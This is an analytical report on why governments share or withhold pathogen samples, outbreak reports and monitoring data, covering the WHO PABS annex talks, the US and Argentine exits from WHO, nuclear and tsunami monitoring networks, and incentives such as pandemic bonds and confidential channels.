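James Love of Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a US group that campaigns for wider access to medicines, wants poor countries to receive vaccines but thinks both camps are bargaining over the wrong thing. He argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) that a company will accept costly terms for a virus only if it cannot get the virus elsewhere. During COVID-19, companies could easily have got it elsewhere because it spread almost everywhere. Since countries may also share outside the PABS system, one government's refusal to share would often achieve little.

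Love thinks artificial intelligence makes it even harder to link a product to a virus. A company might train a model on millions of viral sequences and use it to design a vaccine. The model does not store each sequence as a separate record, so it would be nearly impossible to prove that one country's sequence contributed to the design. A contract that applies only when a company uses PABS data would then be hard to enforce.

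Love would instead enforce benefit sharing when companies seek approval to sell their products. Each country in the agreement would require the maker of a pandemic vaccine, drug or test to show that it had a contract with WHO before registering or selling the product there. The rule would apply whether or not the company had used PABS material. Companies would find this rule harder to avoid than limits on access to a virus, because they may be able to get the virus from another country but cannot easily replace a large market.

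| | Federated model | Hybrid model | KEI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and data | Countries or regional centers | WHO-linked laboratories and recognized databases | No single holder, with open access encouraged |
| What a company must do to get access | Accept the holder's terms and sign with WHO | Depends on the supplier's choice | No benefit-sharing contract needed |
| What makes it provide doses | Its access contract | Its contract, if it has signed one | The need for a contract to sell its product |

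Love's objection fits Indonesia's experience, since its leverage depended on having a strain that others could not easily get. Withholding can still work in the first days or weeks of an outbreak, when one country may have the only samples. But delay also does the most damage then, to that country's own people as well as to others.

Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, answered the leverage argument when talks resumed in November. It told negotiators that "availability somewhere" was not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries would share faster "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This is a good reason to think contracts would make suppliers more willing to share, but it does not explain why a company that already has the sequence would sign one.

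The South Centre has a better answer to that problem. It wants governments to require commercial users in their territory to sign WHO contracts, and to enforce those contracts, so that compliance would not depend only on a company's need for samples. This is close to Love's proposal, which does not rule out access contracts. The two still differ on whether a company should have to sign before it gets access to the pathogen, a requirement that may cause delay.

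Love's plan would be hardest to enforce in a pandemic, when a health minister would have to keep a working vaccine from frightened citizens because its maker had not signed with WHO. Love concedes that governments could ignore the rule, and says that some countries oppose it because they do not want to enforce it or doubt that others would. The plan would work best if companies had to sign well before an emergency. The United States, a very large drug market, has left WHO and would not be bound, so much of the pressure on companies would have to come from the European Union and other large markets.

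### American deals outside the system

While these talks continued, the United States began negotiating health agreements with individual countries. Under these deals, a country must share pathogen samples and data with the American government in exchange for health aid. The United States had signed nearly three dozen by late April 2026. Moon compares them to termites in a house still under construction, because they could let countries bypass their common obligations.

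Some deals with the United States have met resistance. In December 2025, a Kenyan court suspended the data-sharing part of Kenya's agreement a week after the two governments signed it. In February 2026, Zimbabwe's government announced that it had ended talks on a $367 million deal. It objected that the United States wanted biological samples but would not guarantee access to the medical products made from them. Indonesia had made a similar complaint about H5N1.

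Refusing is expensive for a government that relies on American money to treat HIV. The aid is available now, whereas the benefits in Article 12 depend on an annex that does not exist. A bilateral deal could also get a new virus to a capable laboratory sooner than waiting for a stalled negotiation to finish, and the country would still be free to send the same samples to WHO.

The deals nevertheless weaken the developing countries' position in Geneva. If the American government passes samples on to companies, those companies have less reason to sign a WHO contract, and members of the Africa Group will have helped to supply them. How serious the conflict becomes depends on which model the annex adopts. The hybrid model allows such separate deals. Under "no contract, no transfer", a government could end up having promised Washington samples that it had also promised to release only under a WHO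 contract.

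## Who joins monitoring networks, who stays silent and who leaves?

Almost every government belongs to some international monitoring network, and few have ever left one, but membership doesn't reliably show what a government shares. Turkmenistan stayed in WHO throughout the COVID-19 pandemic and never reported a case. The United States left WHO in January 2026, but about five weeks later its scientists took part in the WHO meeting that chooses flu vaccine strains. States decide separately whether to join, contribute and leave, and what they contribute usually affects other countries most.

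### Who sends flu viruses

GISRS, the laboratory network that shares flu viruses, has very wide membership. According to CDC training slides from 2026, national laboratories in 135 WHO member states report data to it. The network tests 50,000 to 150,000 samples a week. Laboratories mostly report how many samples they tested, how many contained flu, and of which type. Sending the viruses themselves takes more work, and countries differ greatly in how many they send.

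WHO's flu center in Melbourne received 12,180 samples from 23 countries in 2024, 81% of them from Australia, according to *Report on influenza viruses received and tested* (Miller, Diefenbach-Elstob and colleagues, 2026). Three small countries, Fiji, Brunei and Timor-Leste, sent 961 between them, while the other 19 averaged about 70 each, so population does not determine how much a country sends.

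Viruses can also arrive too late to be useful. Pereyaslov, Zemtsova and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the representativeness of influenza viruses*, studied shipments to the London center from WHO's European region, which has 53 member states and extends into central Asia. In the 2010–11 season, each contributing country sent between 5 and 207 viruses. About half of the specimens collected before the deadline for the February vaccine meeting arrived after that deadline. On average, specimens took 90 days to get from patient to London, and those from central Asia took 181 days. Only one central Asian specimen arrived in time over two seasons.

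Most of the likely reasons were mundane. Flu peaked later in the east, and some laboratories had trouble growing the virus. Except in poorer countries, WHO's shipping fund paid for only one shipment per laboratory in 2011–12, which may have encouraged laboratories to wait until the season ended. Twelve of the 53 states had no WHO-recognized flu center, so the network's terms did not require them to send anything.

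Some countries contribute a lot of one kind of data and none of another. India accounted for 52% of the specimens that WHO's South-East Asia region processed between 2015 and 2023. But *An analysis of WHO FluNet and FluID influenza surveillance data* (Kakkar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found figures on flu-like illness for nine countries, and India was not among them. Only two of the region's 11 members, Bhutan and Indonesia, supplied illness data for the whole period. Indonesia had stopped sharing H5N1 viruses in 2006, so a government can dispute one part of a network and reliably contribute to another.

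Outside money has helped many countries take part. *Strengthening influenza surveillance capacity in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* describes nearly two decades of American support there, during which the number of countries reporting virus data rose from 4 to 18. WHO says that 33 countries in Africa now report virus data and 15 report illness data, and it gives much of the credit to company payments under the PIP Framework.

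Countries can keep participating after their funding falls, at least for a while. Those surveyed in *Influenza surveillance capacity improvements in Africa during 2011‐2017* kept sending viruses after outside funding fell by 37%. They tested more samples over those years but did not send more viruses abroad, perhaps because WHO's centers can analyze only a limited number. So a country may send few viruses because it was asked for few.

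National laboratories decide which influenza viruses to send abroad. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which also serves as WHO's office for the Americas, advises them to choose a subset of recent samples, giving priority to viruses they cannot identify, clinically significant cases and unusual outbreaks (*Operational guidance for sharing seasonal influenza viruses with WHO Collaborating Centres*). Other countries most need to see these viruses, but a worried government would also most want to hold them back. The foreign centers that receive the samples have no routine way of knowing which others a laboratory kept.

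### Members that report almost nothing

Lencucha and Bandara (2021) point out in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* that Turkmenistan gave no information about COVID-19 to international bodies or its own citizens. A WHO team visited in July 2020 and advised the government to act as if the virus were circulating. The next month WHO announced that the president had agreed to let it test samples in foreign laboratories, but the government did not hand over the samples. Turkmenistan remained a WHO member in good standing, with a vote and access to whatever other states reported.

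North Korea has reported flu data since 2017, but until May 2022 it said it had no COVID-19 cases. Evidently, a state that routinely reports a familiar disease may still not report a frightening one.

Turkmenistan's government seems more likely to have stayed silent for a domestic reason, such as protecting its claim to have kept the country safe, than to avoid the reporting penalty. It had little foreign income to lose by reporting cases, because few tourists visit and the country's main export, natural gas, travels by pipeline.

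Some states stay silent because they lack resources, not for political reasons. Libya had built a flu monitoring program of 15 sites by 2025, but it did no systematic sampling that year because it lacked money and test kits, according to *Sentinel Surveillance of Influenza A in Libya*.

### Why two governments left WHO

President Donald Trump started the American withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, with Executive Order 14155 (*Fact Sheet*, US Department of Health and Human Services [HHS]). He had also begun a withdrawal in 2020, but his successor stopped it. In the 2025 order, Trump complained of "unfairly onerous payments", noting that China had a far larger population and paid far less. When the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, HHS gave three reasons: WHO's mishandling of COVID-19, its failure to adopt urgent reforms, and its inability to show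 independence from "the inappropriate political influence of WHO member states" (HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026)). The secretaries of state and health said the country was "freeing itself from its constraints" (Rubio and Kennedy (2026), in *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health*).

The complaint about political influence at WHO has some basis. The Associated Press later reported that WHO officials complained privately in January 2020 about how little China was telling them, even as WHO publicly praised China's openness. But the US withdrawal did not give WHO any more power to make governments share data, and the United States lost its vote on reforms.

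The United States had rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR in July 2025, while it was still a member of WHO. It called the wording vague and broad, and objected that the amendments would encourage WHO to pursue political aims such as solidarity instead of quick, effective action. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also said they would allow propaganda and censorship. The government's announcement wrongly claimed that the amended rules would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, but WHO's recommendations remain non-binding. The objection to vague wording is fairer, though the vagueness mostly leaves governments more discretion.

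A country can reject the amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) and stay in WHO, as Italy did. A country can also be a party to the IHR without belonging to WHO, as the Holy See and Liechtenstein are. The United States rejected the amendments and left WHO. Its rejection left the older version of the rules in place, but it is unclear whether that version still binds the country now that it has left WHO.

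Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave as well. President Javier Milei's government blamed WHO for promoting long lockdowns without scientific support, and said it would not let an international organization interfere in Argentina's sovereignty or health policy. The government considers its membership to have ended in March 2026, a year after it gave formal notice. The legal position is less clear, because WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving and Argentina, unlike the United States in 1948, did not reserve the right to leave when it joined. When the Soviet Union and several of its allies announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, WHO listed them as inactive members, and most came back within a decade.

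Both governments said they wanted control over their own health policy and resented how WHO had behaved in the last pandemic. Both leaders had also campaigned against international institutions in general, so WHO may have been a convenient target. Neither government said that reporting outbreaks had hurt its trade, and neither demanded vaccines in return for its viruses. The reporting penalty and viral sovereignty, which explain much of the behavior described in earlier sections, therefore explain little about these two exits.

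Governments that remain in WHO also resist new commitments. A United Nations declaration on future pandemics failed to win endorsement in September 2026 after the United States and the European Union objected, according to CIDRAP's *US, EU object to UN declaration on future pandemics*.

### What the United States and Argentina still share

The United States stopped funding WHO and withdrew its staff during the year before its exit (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). HHS said it would have only limited dealings with WHO, to complete the withdrawal, according to a notice from AABB, an association of blood banks (*US Completes Withdrawal From WHO*, 2026). American work with WHO on flu vaccines continued, although HHS's statement, taken literally, would have ended it. CDC sent staff to the vaccine meeting in February 2026 after weeks of uncertainty about whether it would (WGCU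 News, 2026). In April, WHO still listed the United States among the hosts of its seven flu collaborating centers (WHO, *Science, surveillance and solidarity*, 2026).

Countries also kept sharing flu viruses, at least during the notice period. *Detection and characterization of antiviral-resistant viruses during the influenza season of 2024–25* (Patel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CDC's laboratory received 2,317 flu viruses from 51 other countries that season. One came from a 77-year-old man in Argentina who was sampled in June 2025, four months after Argentina had announced that it would leave the WHO. CDC analyzed his virus as part of the WHO's network, although the United States was leaving the WHO too.

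The evidence for 2026 is thinner. CDC's slides invite foreign laboratories to send up to four shipments a year, each with about 30 recent specimens, and the last was due in October or November 2026. They don't show how many arrived. They do show how many H3N2 viruses, one of the two main types of influenza A in people, each center had compared with the existing vaccine strain for the February meeting:

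| WHO collaborating center | H3N2 viruses compared | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2,177 | 49% |
| Australia | 1,453 | 33% |
| Japan | 293 | 7% |
| United Kingdom | 262 | 6% |
| United States | 221 | 5% |

The American share is small, but these figures cover only one type of flu and one laboratory test, and CDC relies partly on a different test. We also can't conclude that CDC's role has shrunk without the same count for earlier years. The figures do show that the system could now do without the American center's H3N2 results more easily than the Chinese center's.

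Michigan Public (2025) reported in November that WHO's centers were receiving fewer samples, though WHO would not say how many. Demetre Daskalakis, who had recently resigned from a senior post at CDC, worried that countries might become wary of sharing data with the United States. Three months later, WHO's Maria Van Kerkhove said that the circulation of samples had dipped only slightly because of funding problems and that shipments had resumed. If she is right, the loss of funding did more harm than the US withdrawal itself. The United States had paid for much of the flu monitoring in poorer countries, so its departure could reduce what those countries report even if none of them changes its policy.

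The United States would also lose if the exchange broke down. CDC normally receives about a dozen candidate vaccine viruses from the network, and manufacturers need these viruses to mass-produce a pandemic vaccine. This probably explains why the United States has kept a place in the flu system while leaving the rest of WHO.

It also has other sources. Its military monitors flu in more than 30 countries, and results from some of them, including Ghana and Vietnam, also go into WHO's data (*Relevance and Comparability of Global Laboratory Molecular Detection of Influenza*). Congo and Uganda told CDC directly about the 2026 Ebola outbreak. The bilateral health agreements described in the previous section could add samples. A large, rich country that leaves can therefore replace some of what it loses, but Argentina would find this much harder.

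The United States also sends information to WHO. In November 2025, ten months after giving notice of its withdrawal, it reported the first known human infection with H5N5, another bird flu. This is reassuring, but the United States had little to lose by reporting a single case with no sign of spread between people.

### Nuclear tests and the Russian stations

Governments face similar choices in monitoring networks unrelated to disease. The four cases below are well known largely because something went wrong, and three involve Moscow. They were not chosen at random, so they can illustrate how such networks fail but not how often.

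The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring network already operates. The network is designed to have 321 stations around the world. They monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for shock waves, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Host countries run the stations and send the data to a center in Vienna, which passes them on to all the states that have signed the treaty.

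On 8 August 2019 an explosion at Nyonoksa, a missile test range on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. Four of the network's stations picked up the blast, three through the ground and one through the air. Two days later the two Russian radiation stations closest to the site, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. Two more Russian radiation stations, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August.

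The operators reported communication and network problems. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that sending data was voluntary in any case. The Dubna and Bilibino stations were back by about 20 August and began sending the missing data. Nobody outside Russia has proved that the interruption was deliberate, but four radiation stations are very unlikely to have failed by coincidence within days of a radioactive accident.

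The missing data might have revealed a military secret. The mix of radioactive substances in the air can show whether they came from a working reactor, and American officials believed Russia had been recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea. Russia said the accident involved an "isotope power source". Later that month, its weather agency published a list of substances it had found nearby, which outside experts took as a sign of a reactor. The interruption therefore hid little and drew attention to the accident.

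Each station digitally signs its data so that analysts in Vienna can tell whether anyone has altered it. This makes the data hard to falsify, but a host country can still cut the connection.

Here too, states' participation in the network has not always matched their formal commitment to the treaty. The United States has never ratified the treaty, yet it hosts dozens of stations and is the network's largest funder. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but said it would keep its stations running.

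### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometers away. Workers there first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish officials traced the radiation to the Soviet Union and asked for an explanation, and Moscow announced the accident that evening.

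Governments then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in a few weeks and adopted it that September. If an accident causes or may cause a release that could matter for another country's radiation safety, the state concerned must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must also pass on what it knows about the time, place and likely cause, and the amount and type of radioactive material released. These details could expose a badly run power station or the workings of a military plant.

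A state that has a nuclear accident decides for itself whether the release could matter to other countries. The duty to report covers reactors wherever they are, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Russia could argue that the Nyonoksa accident posed no danger to other countries, and no one had the authority to overrule it.

Japan reported the trouble at its Fukushima plant to the agency on the day of the earthquake in March 2011, but it could hardly have hidden an accident that the world was watching on television. A release in autumn 2017 was less visible, and no government ever notified anyone of an accident. Monitoring stations across Europe found ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from used nuclear fuel. In 2019 Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant that reprocesses such fuel. Russia denied responsibility.

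No state can switch off its neighbors' radiation detectors. These detectors can show that something happened and roughly where, but the cause may remain unknown unless the state that had the accident explains it.

### A missile-warning center that never opened

In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached them. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin before the rocket fell into the sea.

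To prevent such mistakes, the United States and Russia agreed in June 2000 to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers would work there together and see within moments what the other country's warning systems had detected. For a ballistic missile, each side would share the launch time and area, the missile's general class and direction, and where and when it was expected to land.

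The United States and Russia had already tried a smaller version. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat with American colleagues at a base in Colorado in case the date change caused computer errors in warning systems. There were no false alarms, but American sensors detected short-range missiles that Russia was firing into Chechnya, so the Russian officers saw American data on their own country's war.

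The center in Moscow never opened. The two governments first disagreed about who would pay taxes on the project and who would be liable for accidents during construction. Disputes over missile defense and, later, Ukraine removed much of the political interest. Two governments that badly wanted the center probably would not have let a tax dispute stop it, though each may have been willing in principle and cared more about other things.

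The data would also have exposed weaknesses. If a launch was missing from one side's data, the other side would learn that those satellites or radars had missed it. Russia had more to fear from this because its warning satellites were in poor condition by 2000. The agreement limited this exposure by having each side share processed results instead of raw signals. Each side would have kept control of its own sensors and could have withheld a detection, though the other would probably have seen the same launch.

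### Tsunamis and India's seismometers

The Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system when an earthquake off Sumatra on 26 December 2004 caused a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people. Scientists at the Pacific warning center in Hawaii detected the earthquake within minutes but had few contacts in the countries at risk. Governments began building a system the next year under UNESCO, the United Nations agency that coordinates ocean science. Australia, India and Indonesia now analyze earthquakes and sea levels for the whole region. They send forecasts to national centers, and each government decides whether to warn its public.

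Earthquakes are nobody's fault, and reporting one brings no trade ban. India was still reluctant to share raw seismic data in real time, because seismometers also record underground nuclear tests. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and has not signed the test-ban treaty. It built a network of 17 stations for tsunami warning but shares data internationally from only three, at Port Blair, Minicoy and Shillong, all far from its test site in the western desert.

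India's caution may do little harm to other countries, since seismometers all over the world pick up any earthquake large enough to cause an ocean-wide tsunami. But nearby stations can save minutes, which is most of the time available on a coast close to the earthquake. The test-ban network helps by also sending its data to tsunami warning centers in about 20 countries.

Neglect has probably done more damage than secrecy. After a tsunami struck Palu, Indonesia, in 2018, a disaster agency spokesman said the country's 22 warning buoys had not worked since 2012. Working buoys would have helped little at Palu because the first waves arrived within minutes, but they might have helped with a tsunami that began farther away.

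### When switching off works

| Network | What states share | What else it may reveal | Who runs the sensors | Can a state cut off its own data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Ground, ocean, air and radiation readings | Secret weapons or reactors | Host countries, to common standards | Yes, but foreign stations may detect the event |
| Nuclear accidents | A report on the accident | Poor safety, military plants | Each country | It can stay silent, but fallout crosses borders |
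| Missile launches (planned) | Processed data on launches | Gaps in warning systems | Each country | Yes, but the other side has its own sensors |
| Tsunamis | Seismic and sea-level data, forecasts | Underground nuclear tests | Each country | Yes, but large earthquakes register worldwide |

In all four cases, states controlled their own sensors and no one could force them to send data, so none had to leave a network to withhold something. Russia could let four stations stop transmitting for a few days, and India could choose which three to connect. Withholding some data has fewer drawbacks than leaving, because a government keeps its access to everyone else's data and can blame a technical fault. This may help explain why formal departures are so rare. The American and Argentine exits were unusual in that both governments wanted people to notice.

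The tsunami case suggests that a state may hold back data even if reporting the danger itself would do it no harm. India was worried about the other information its instruments collect. States often respond to such worries by sharing a narrower product, such as a forecast or a processed launch report. Indonesia did something similar in 2007, when it reported its human cases of H5N1 but withheld the virus samples. This compromise works for tsunamis, because a coastal town needs only the warning, but it works less well for flu, because vaccine developers need more than case counts.

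The other difference is how soon outsiders can learn of an event on their own. Seismic waves cross an ocean in minutes, and the radiation from Chernobyl reached Sweden in two days, but no foreign instrument can detect the first cases of an unfamiliar fever in a remote district.

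## What has persuaded mistrustful states to share warnings?

Since the 1990s, messages such as a local doctor's email about an unfamiliar fever have made outbreaks harder to hide. These messages can reveal first cases that no foreign instrument can detect. Governments have also shared more when reporting earned them something they wanted, or when the organization receiving their information could keep it confidential. Small groups of neighboring countries may help too, though the evidence is weaker.

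### News that does not wait for the government

ProMED, the email service that carried the first international news of SARS and MERS, has operated since 1994. Its specialist editors check tips from readers and the local press, and post news without asking any government for clearance. In 1997 Canada and WHO started the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which uses software to search the world's news for signs of disease. WHO has said that more than 60% of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources.

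These services discourage concealment by making exposure more likely, and they don't have to make it certain. In the earlier example, raising the chance of a leak from 50% to just above 62% would have been enough to make the health minister report the outbreak.

*Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014) looked for this effect in 318 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009. The study measured the days between the first record of each outbreak and the first public report by anyone. Its model gives every undisclosed outbreak a probability p of becoming public on any given day, so the expected lag is (1 − p)/p days. If p is 1 in 11, for example, the expected lag is 10 days. The study then tested whether p depended on press freedom, internet use, health spending, mobile phones or whether the disease came from animals.

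Press freedom and internet use had the strongest links to faster reporting. The expected reporting lag fell from more than a month in a country with no internet users to one day where 75 people in 100 were online. In the model, each extra user per 100 people shortens the lag by a fixed percentage, which works out at 4% or 5%. Countries that spent more on health did not have shorter lags, so the link with internet use probably doesn't just reflect better-funded hospitals.

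The study shows an association, and its model did not include the calendar year. Internet use rose almost everywhere during those 13 years, while laboratories improved and WHO's rules changed, so the association may reflect general progress rather than the internet. A shorter lag also shows only that the public found out sooner, and the government may have been as reluctant as before.

Tsai and colleagues matched WHO's public notices about bird flu and H1N1 from 2003 to June 2009 with ProMED's posts on the same events. Across 322 matched reports, ProMED was 4.09 days earlier on average, but the gap ranged from 54 days earlier to 37 days later. In 206 cases, WHO was either ahead or less than three days behind. The researchers left out 101 matches in which ProMED was passing on WHO's own news, which makes ProMED's average lead look larger.

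The gap between unofficial and official news of an outbreak appears to be a poor measure of how much governments hide. The odds of a gap longer than three days were about ten times as high in free countries as in unfree ones, although that estimate is very imprecise. Newspapers in free countries report an outbreak while officials are still completing their procedures. The gap may be small in unfree countries because the unofficial news is as late as the official news.

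Outside detection therefore works worst where governments can most easily conceal outbreaks, as in Turkmenistan. The services are also fragile. Many of ProMED's editors stopped work in August 2023 because they had not been paid, and *The Globe and Mail* reported in 2020 that Canada's network had stopped issuing international alerts in 2019. News reports also cannot replace virus samples, as the dispute over Indonesia's H5N1 viruses showed.

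### Rewards that depend on a report

A laboratory grant makes outbreaks cheaper to find, but the government usually keeps the equipment whether or not it reports them. The reporting model predicts that the government may also cut its own spending on surveillance. Giving a reward only after a government reports an outbreak affects its decision to report, as subsidized vaccine seems to have done for meningitis in Africa. The meningitis study did not compare vaccine with laboratory grants, so the case for tying rewards to reports is partly theoretical. Grants clearly help governments that are willing to report but lack the means, as American support for flu laboratories in the Eastern Mediterranean did.

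Money could serve as a reward too, if it came quickly. WHO estimated that an effective response to the West African Ebola epidemic would have cost $5 million in the first month and $71 million three months later, according to the Center for Global Development, a research organization in Washington. The World Bank responded to the epidemic by creating the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which in 2017 sold the first pandemic bonds.

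Investors who bought the bonds received regular interest. If no qualifying epidemic occurred within three years, they got their money back. If one did, they lost some or all of it, and the World Bank gave it to poor countries for their response. With some similar contracts, the bonds provided up to $425 million of cover. Donors paid the premiums. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout, which included these:

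- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- At least 250 people had died in developing countries.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- The number of cases in developing countries was growing exponentially.

For COVID-19, the 12 weeks ran from 31 December 2019 to late March 2020. An outside company then had to calculate the growth rate over two weeks, and it reported on 17 April that the outbreak had met every condition. Ten days later the facility divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, but it did not finish transferring the money until 30 September. The total was low because the larger class of bonds and contracts, worth $275 million, could pay out only a sixth of its value for coronaviruses. The smaller class paid out its full $150 million.

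The delay did less damage than it might seem to from a rich country. When the bonds paid out, the world's poorest countries had recorded only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the global total, though many had little capacity to test. The payout conditions were a worse problem during the Ebola outbreak in Congo. Ebola had killed about 1,700 people there by July 2019, but the bonds paid nothing because no second country had 20 deaths. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) quotes the economist Lawrence Summers, who called the facility "an embarrassing mistake". According to *Consider inequality*, an article from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions.

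A separate cash fund with looser rules did give $61.4 million to fight two Ebola outbreaks in Congo. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, counts this flexibility among the facility's successes. It also points out that the bonds were meant for epidemics that spread across several countries, so critics of the missed Ebola payout should question that choice more than the formula.

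However, the bonds gave countries almost no incentive to report. A country that reported its first case and contained the outbreak would never have qualified for a payout. Countries that did qualify each received $1 million to $15 million for their COVID-19 response, but nothing for lost trade, which can cost far more. The World Bank let the bonds expire in July 2020.

The conditions were strict partly because investors would hardly have insured every small outbreak. Outbreaks are also harder to insure than earthquakes. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance fund announced within hours that it would pay, because the trigger was the earthquake's magnitude, which seismometers measure. Outbreak insurance usually relies on case counts from the government that will receive the money. If a few reported cases are enough to trigger a payment, insurers have to trust that government.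 If insurers require many laboratory-confirmed deaths, the money comes late, and countries with few laboratories may never qualify.

A newer policy for Senegal comes closer to rewarding early reporting. The payout depends on the number of laboratory-confirmed cases for Ebola and Marburg, and on how many districts have passed an alert or epidemic threshold for meningitis. Madhav and colleagues think insurance could encourage countries to look harder for disease, but note that payouts are usually small compared with the cost of good surveillance and the risk of trade restrictions.

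### A body that can keep a secret

Some governments stay silent about other countries' misconduct even when they want the world to know. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials recognized that publicity would help other countries stop the program, but kept the information to themselves. Publishing intelligence can reveal how a government got it, which can help others avoid being watched. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

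*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) names this problem. A state faces a disclosure dilemma only if it would gain from others knowing something but would be harmed by how they used the details. Companies face it too, when the figures that would prove an unfair trade practice would also help their competitors. Leaving out the sensitive details seldom solves the problem, because other governments know the accuser has an interest in the outcome and want evidence.

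States may be willing to share sensitive evidence privately with an international organization if it has secure storage, strict limits on access and a reputation for neutrality. The organization's experts check the evidence against other sources, and it then publishes its conclusions without the sensitive details. In their book *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organizations have some procedure for handling confidential information. They argue that the protection doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the secret stays hidden from most others. An official at one organization told them that its members assume a few states known for cyber espionage can get into some of its systems, but use the systems anyway.

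Carnegie and Carson's main evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Until inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden weapons program in the early 1990s, the agency mostly checked nuclear activities that states had declared. It then began to accept intelligence from member states about one another. Carnegie and Carson gathered new data on these disclosures and examined every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

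Secrecy is unlikely to explain all of this. The Cold War had just ended, which Carnegie and Carson themselves say made the reforms politically possible. The agency was also putting more effort into finding hidden sites, and governments have more reason to share tips with an agency that will act on them. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia provides some independent evidence that protecting secrets encourages sharing. The United States had been reluctant to give it classified evidence, but shared more after the tribunal adopted stronger protections, and this helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

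WHO has a restricted channel too. The IHR require it to send governments the information they need "in confidence", which it does through the Event Information Site, a website open only to national focal points and other authorized users. The atomic agency can hold a document that no other member sees, but WHO's site informs almost every government, including those that might penalize the reporting country by banning its meat or travelers. The site can keep news from the public for a short time, but not from the officials who impose such penalties. In January 2025, for example, WHO told its members about Tanzania's suspected Marburg cases one day before it published a notice.

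More fundamentally, the nuclear evidence may not apply to outbreaks because the states that shared intelligence with the atomic agency were exposing someone else, usually a rival, while a government that reports its own outbreak exposes itself. Carnegie and Carson's theory predicts that a state will withhold information that harms only itself. Confidentiality is more likely to help when one government learns of another's outbreak from a spy or an intercepted message. But the IHR offer such a government little protection, because WHO must normally pass an unofficial report to the country concerned and may hide the source only where this is "duly justified".

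Secrecy also delays public warning. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The United States had reportedly briefed the atomic agency on Iran's secret nuclear activities nearly three months earlier (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). Inspectors can use that time to prepare, because a uranium plant takes years to build. A similar delay in an outbreak would leave nurses treating patients without protection.

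The other drawback is unequal influence. Governments decide which secrets to share, and nobody can tell what they have kept back. The United States gives the atomic agency more intelligence than any other state does. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book, this has led the agency to examine Iran more closely than Pakistan, an American ally. The Carnegie Endowment notes that many member states also understood little of how the agency's methods were changing. A country that suspects its rivals of choosing whom the agency examines has less reason to trust the findings, even when the evidence is sound.

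### Neighbors who meet often

The Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance network connects Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand, Vietnam and two Chinese provinces, Yunnan and Guangxi. Their health ministries signed an agreement in 2001. Officials on opposite sides of a border exchange case reports, train together and often know each other personally. In principle, repeated contact gives a government a reason not to close its border at the first report of disease, because its neighbor may not warn it early next time. An official can also phone a counterpart about a suspicious case before either ministry has decided what to say in public.

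In February 2007 a 15-year-old girl from the Vientiane area of Laos crossed into Thailand for hospital treatment, and tests there found H5N1. She was the first known human case in Laos. Health officials from the two countries investigated the case together, and Laos announced it that month.

This case shows that the neighbors could cooperate, but not that the network made Laos more willing to report. A Thai laboratory had already found the virus, so Laos could not have hidden it for long. The members also shared an interest in diseases that crossed their borders, and foreign donors paid for much of the work. Much of what is known about the network comes from people who helped run it. Because the network opened its border sites in stages, a better test would compare how quickly districts reported outbreaks before and after they joined.

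Such groups can cooperate even without good relations between their governments. Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian health officials formed the Middle East Consortium on Infectious Disease Surveillance in 2003. They started with food poisoning, which was relatively uncontroversial, and in 2006 they coordinated their response to bird flu in poultry. Friendships among the officials might explain this cooperation. The case does not show that any of them disclosed an outbreak they would otherwise have hidden.

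### Matching the remedy to the motive

| Reason for silence | Most suitable remedy | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The government hopes nobody will notice | Outside detection | Remote districts and countries that silence doctors and journalists |
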